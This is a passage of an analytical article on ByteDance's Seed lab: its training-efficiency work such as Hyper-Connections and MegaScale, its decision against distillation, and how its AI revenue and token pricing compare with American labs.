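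One of Seed's own results is Hyper-Connections, from late 2024. In most language models, each layer adds its output to a single stream of information running through the network. Hyper-Connections splits this into several parallel streams so that more information can get through. Zhu said that a model that uses only some of its parameters at a time learned 1.8 times as fast with this design. If the 10-trillion-parameter model got the same speedup, and the earlier estimate didn't already include this speedup, the final training run would take about 22,000 H200s for three months instead of 39,000.

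Another is MegaScale, Seed's system for large training runs. In 2023 it used more than 55% of the chips' theoretical speed, at least 1.3 times as much as the main open-source software at the time. Seed has also built models that reuse the same parameters several times, which saves memory. That could be particularly useful in China, where fast memory is the scarcest part of an AI chip.

If the gains from Hyper-Connections and MegaScale multiplied, ByteDance would get about 2.3 times as much from each chip, but Meta alone plans to spend nearly five times ByteDance's raised budget for 2026. Competitors can also use these published improvements. DeepSeek developed Hyper-Connections further and used the result in its V4 model. American labs could do the same, and those with more chips than ByteDance would benefit at least as much as it does.

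Some of the apparent efficiency may also come from distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Zhu called it the easiest way to release a capable model within months. Seed decided against it, partly because a few trillion distilled tokens can improve a model so much that researchers can no longer tell whether their own pre-training was any good. A company that relies on distillation can stay close behind the leading models but will have trouble overtaking them.

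According to 4o4-ai's summary, Lambert was surprised that the best closed models hadn't pulled further ahead in late 2025 and early 2026, given how much more computing power their makers had. He also thinks closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores, which fits the October results on private tests. Efficiency seems to be enough to keep Chinese labs within several months of the leaders on well-known tests. There is much less evidence that it can put them ahead, and ByteDance's decision to build a far larger model suggests that Seed doesn't expect it to.

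### Revenue

ByteDance's AI revenue of about $4 billion a year is more than a third of the $10.7 billion that Rhodium Group found for all Chinese AI models. According to Stan, the Chinese total is about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic report combined. ByteDance's AI revenue is therefore about 4% of theirs.

Price accounts for part of this. Seed2.0 Pro cost $0.47 per million input tokens and $2.37 per million output tokens, less than a tenth of the price of Claude Opus 4.5, so ByteDance had to sell more than ten times as many tokens to earn the same revenue. Doubao 2.1 Pro costs more, about $0.90 and $4.48. Moonshot charges $2 and $10 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the same as OpenAI charges for GPT-6.1 Sol. Buyers will evidently pay American prices for a Chinese model if they think it's good enough, so Doubao's lower price looks like a sign of weaker quality as well as a way to win customers.

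Lambert thinks the long-run gap depends more on economics than on technical ability, because AI revenue attracts the investment that pays for the next model. That is a serious problem for most Chinese labs. Stan reports that private investors put $12.4 billion into Chinese AI in 2025 and $285.9 billion into American AI. ByteDance can draw on Douyin's income, but it still has to sell AI well enough to justify the next, larger budget. Its American rivals already have customers paying for much of their AI budgets.
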